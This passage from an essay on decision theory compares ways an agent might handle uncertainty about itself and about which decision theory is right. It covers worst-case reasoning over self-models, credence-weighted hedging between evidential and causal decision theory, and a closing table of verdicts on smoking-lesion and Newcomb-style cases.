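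Another test gave the learner only ranges for the reward rates, 30–70% for one arm and 40–80% for the other, and let the rates change from step to step. The learner always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would never switch, however well the first arm did, because an adversary might lower that arm's rate after the switch. A Bayesian who considered all the permitted rates equally likely would also choose the second arm.

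The learner also did well on a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 only if the predictor expected one-boxing. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so worst-case reasoning contributed nothing. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and knew how the prediction depended on them.

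None of these tests involved a learner that was unsure about itself, but the rule is easy to apply to one. If a smoke-lover has two self-models, one for each type of robot, its worst result is −90 if it smokes and −100 if it abstains, so it smokes. A robot that dislikes smoking compares −101 with −100 and abstains, so both types choose correctly. In the reversed case, a smoke-lover compares −90 with 0 and mistakenly abstains.

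The gene example is less intuitive. Suppose an evidential agent thinks its self-report is between 90% and 99% accurate. At 90%, smoking is worth −79.0 and abstaining −50.0. At 99%, they are worth −79.9 and −83.3. Both acts do worst at 99%, so an agent that compares worst cases smokes, just as it would if it were certain of the 99% figure. Planning for the worst case therefore doesn't always make an agent act as if its self-knowledge were less accurate.

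So far the learner works only with small sets of models, and only when decisions don't change the agent's later situation. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Someone also has to decide which models to include. If one of them predicts that every option except doing nothing leads to disaster, the agent will do nothing.

### Weighting the two theories by credence

An agent may also be unsure which decision theory is right. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that it should then hedge. One way to do this is to add up each theory's valuation of an act, weighted by the agent's credence in the theory:

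value of A = P(EDT) × V(A) + P(CDT) × U(A)

Both theories use the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities, so their valuations are on the same scale.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure, and an opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. EDT favours taking only the opaque box by 8.8 expected lives, and CDT favours taking both boxes by one life. An agent that weights these differences by its credence in each theory should therefore take only the opaque box if its credence in EDT is above about 10%.

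The wager becomes stronger if many other agents face similar choices and the agent cares about everyone those others would save. Its decision is then evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that an agent with only 1% credence in EDT should still take one box if doing so raises the probability that each of 1,025 other agents one-boxes by one percentage point.

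That one-point gap depends on how well the agent knows itself. If agents sample their acts at a shared rate, the gap is roughly one point after the agent has seen 99 choices made at that rate. After 10,000 choices, the wager would need about 100,000 similar agents. A better self-model therefore weakens the wager, though a large enough population can offset this.

Correlation can also lower the stakes for EDT. Suppose an agent can win $10,000 from a transparent box and perhaps $20,000 from an opaque one, and will give its winnings to charity. Its evil twin faces the same problem at half the scale, makes the same choice and gives its winnings to a cause that exactly offsets the charity's good, dollar for dollar. CDT still favours taking both boxes by $10,000, but EDT's margin in favour of taking one box halves to $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare.

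Some regard it as an open question whether agents should hedge between decision theories at all. An agent that is unsure which theory is right should presumably also be unsure which rule to use for weighting them, and this leads to an infinite regress. Under one rival rule, the agent follows whichever theory it finds most likely.

Hedging also doesn't correct a faulty self-model, because V(A) is calculated from that model. In the gene example with a 90% accurate report, EDT favours abstaining by 29 and CDT favours smoking by 10, so the agent abstains if its credence in EDT is above about 26%. If it wrongly thinks the report is 99% accurate, both theories favour smoking, so it smokes whatever its credence in EDT. Among Demski's robots, smoke-lovers that split their credence evenly between the two theories smoke at only about 2.3 times the exploration rate. For all of them to smoke whenever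 they aren't exploring, their credence in EDT would have to be 10% or less.

### Verdicts compared

The results in the table hold if the gene example's self-report is 90% accurate, the robots have no self-report, the record is long enough to reveal the agent's motives, and the last rule gives each theory a credence of one half. The first two rules use EDT. The robot columns show what a smoke-lover does.

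| Rule | Noisy report of a motive (gene example) | Hidden preferences (robots) | Hidden preferences (reversed case) | Poor forecast of own choice (psychopath button) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated self-report | Abstain | Almost always abstain | Depends on what other smoke-lovers do | Refrain |
| Record of own behaviour | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Press if the record shows he is no psychopath |
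| Cut the link (CDT) | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain | Press while he expects to refrain |
| Gain rule | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain | Refrain |
| Policy set by a designer | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Press, if 1% of people are psychopaths |
| Worst case over self-models | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain | Refrain |
| Equal weight on CDT and EDT | Abstain | Almost always abstain | Abstain | Refrain |
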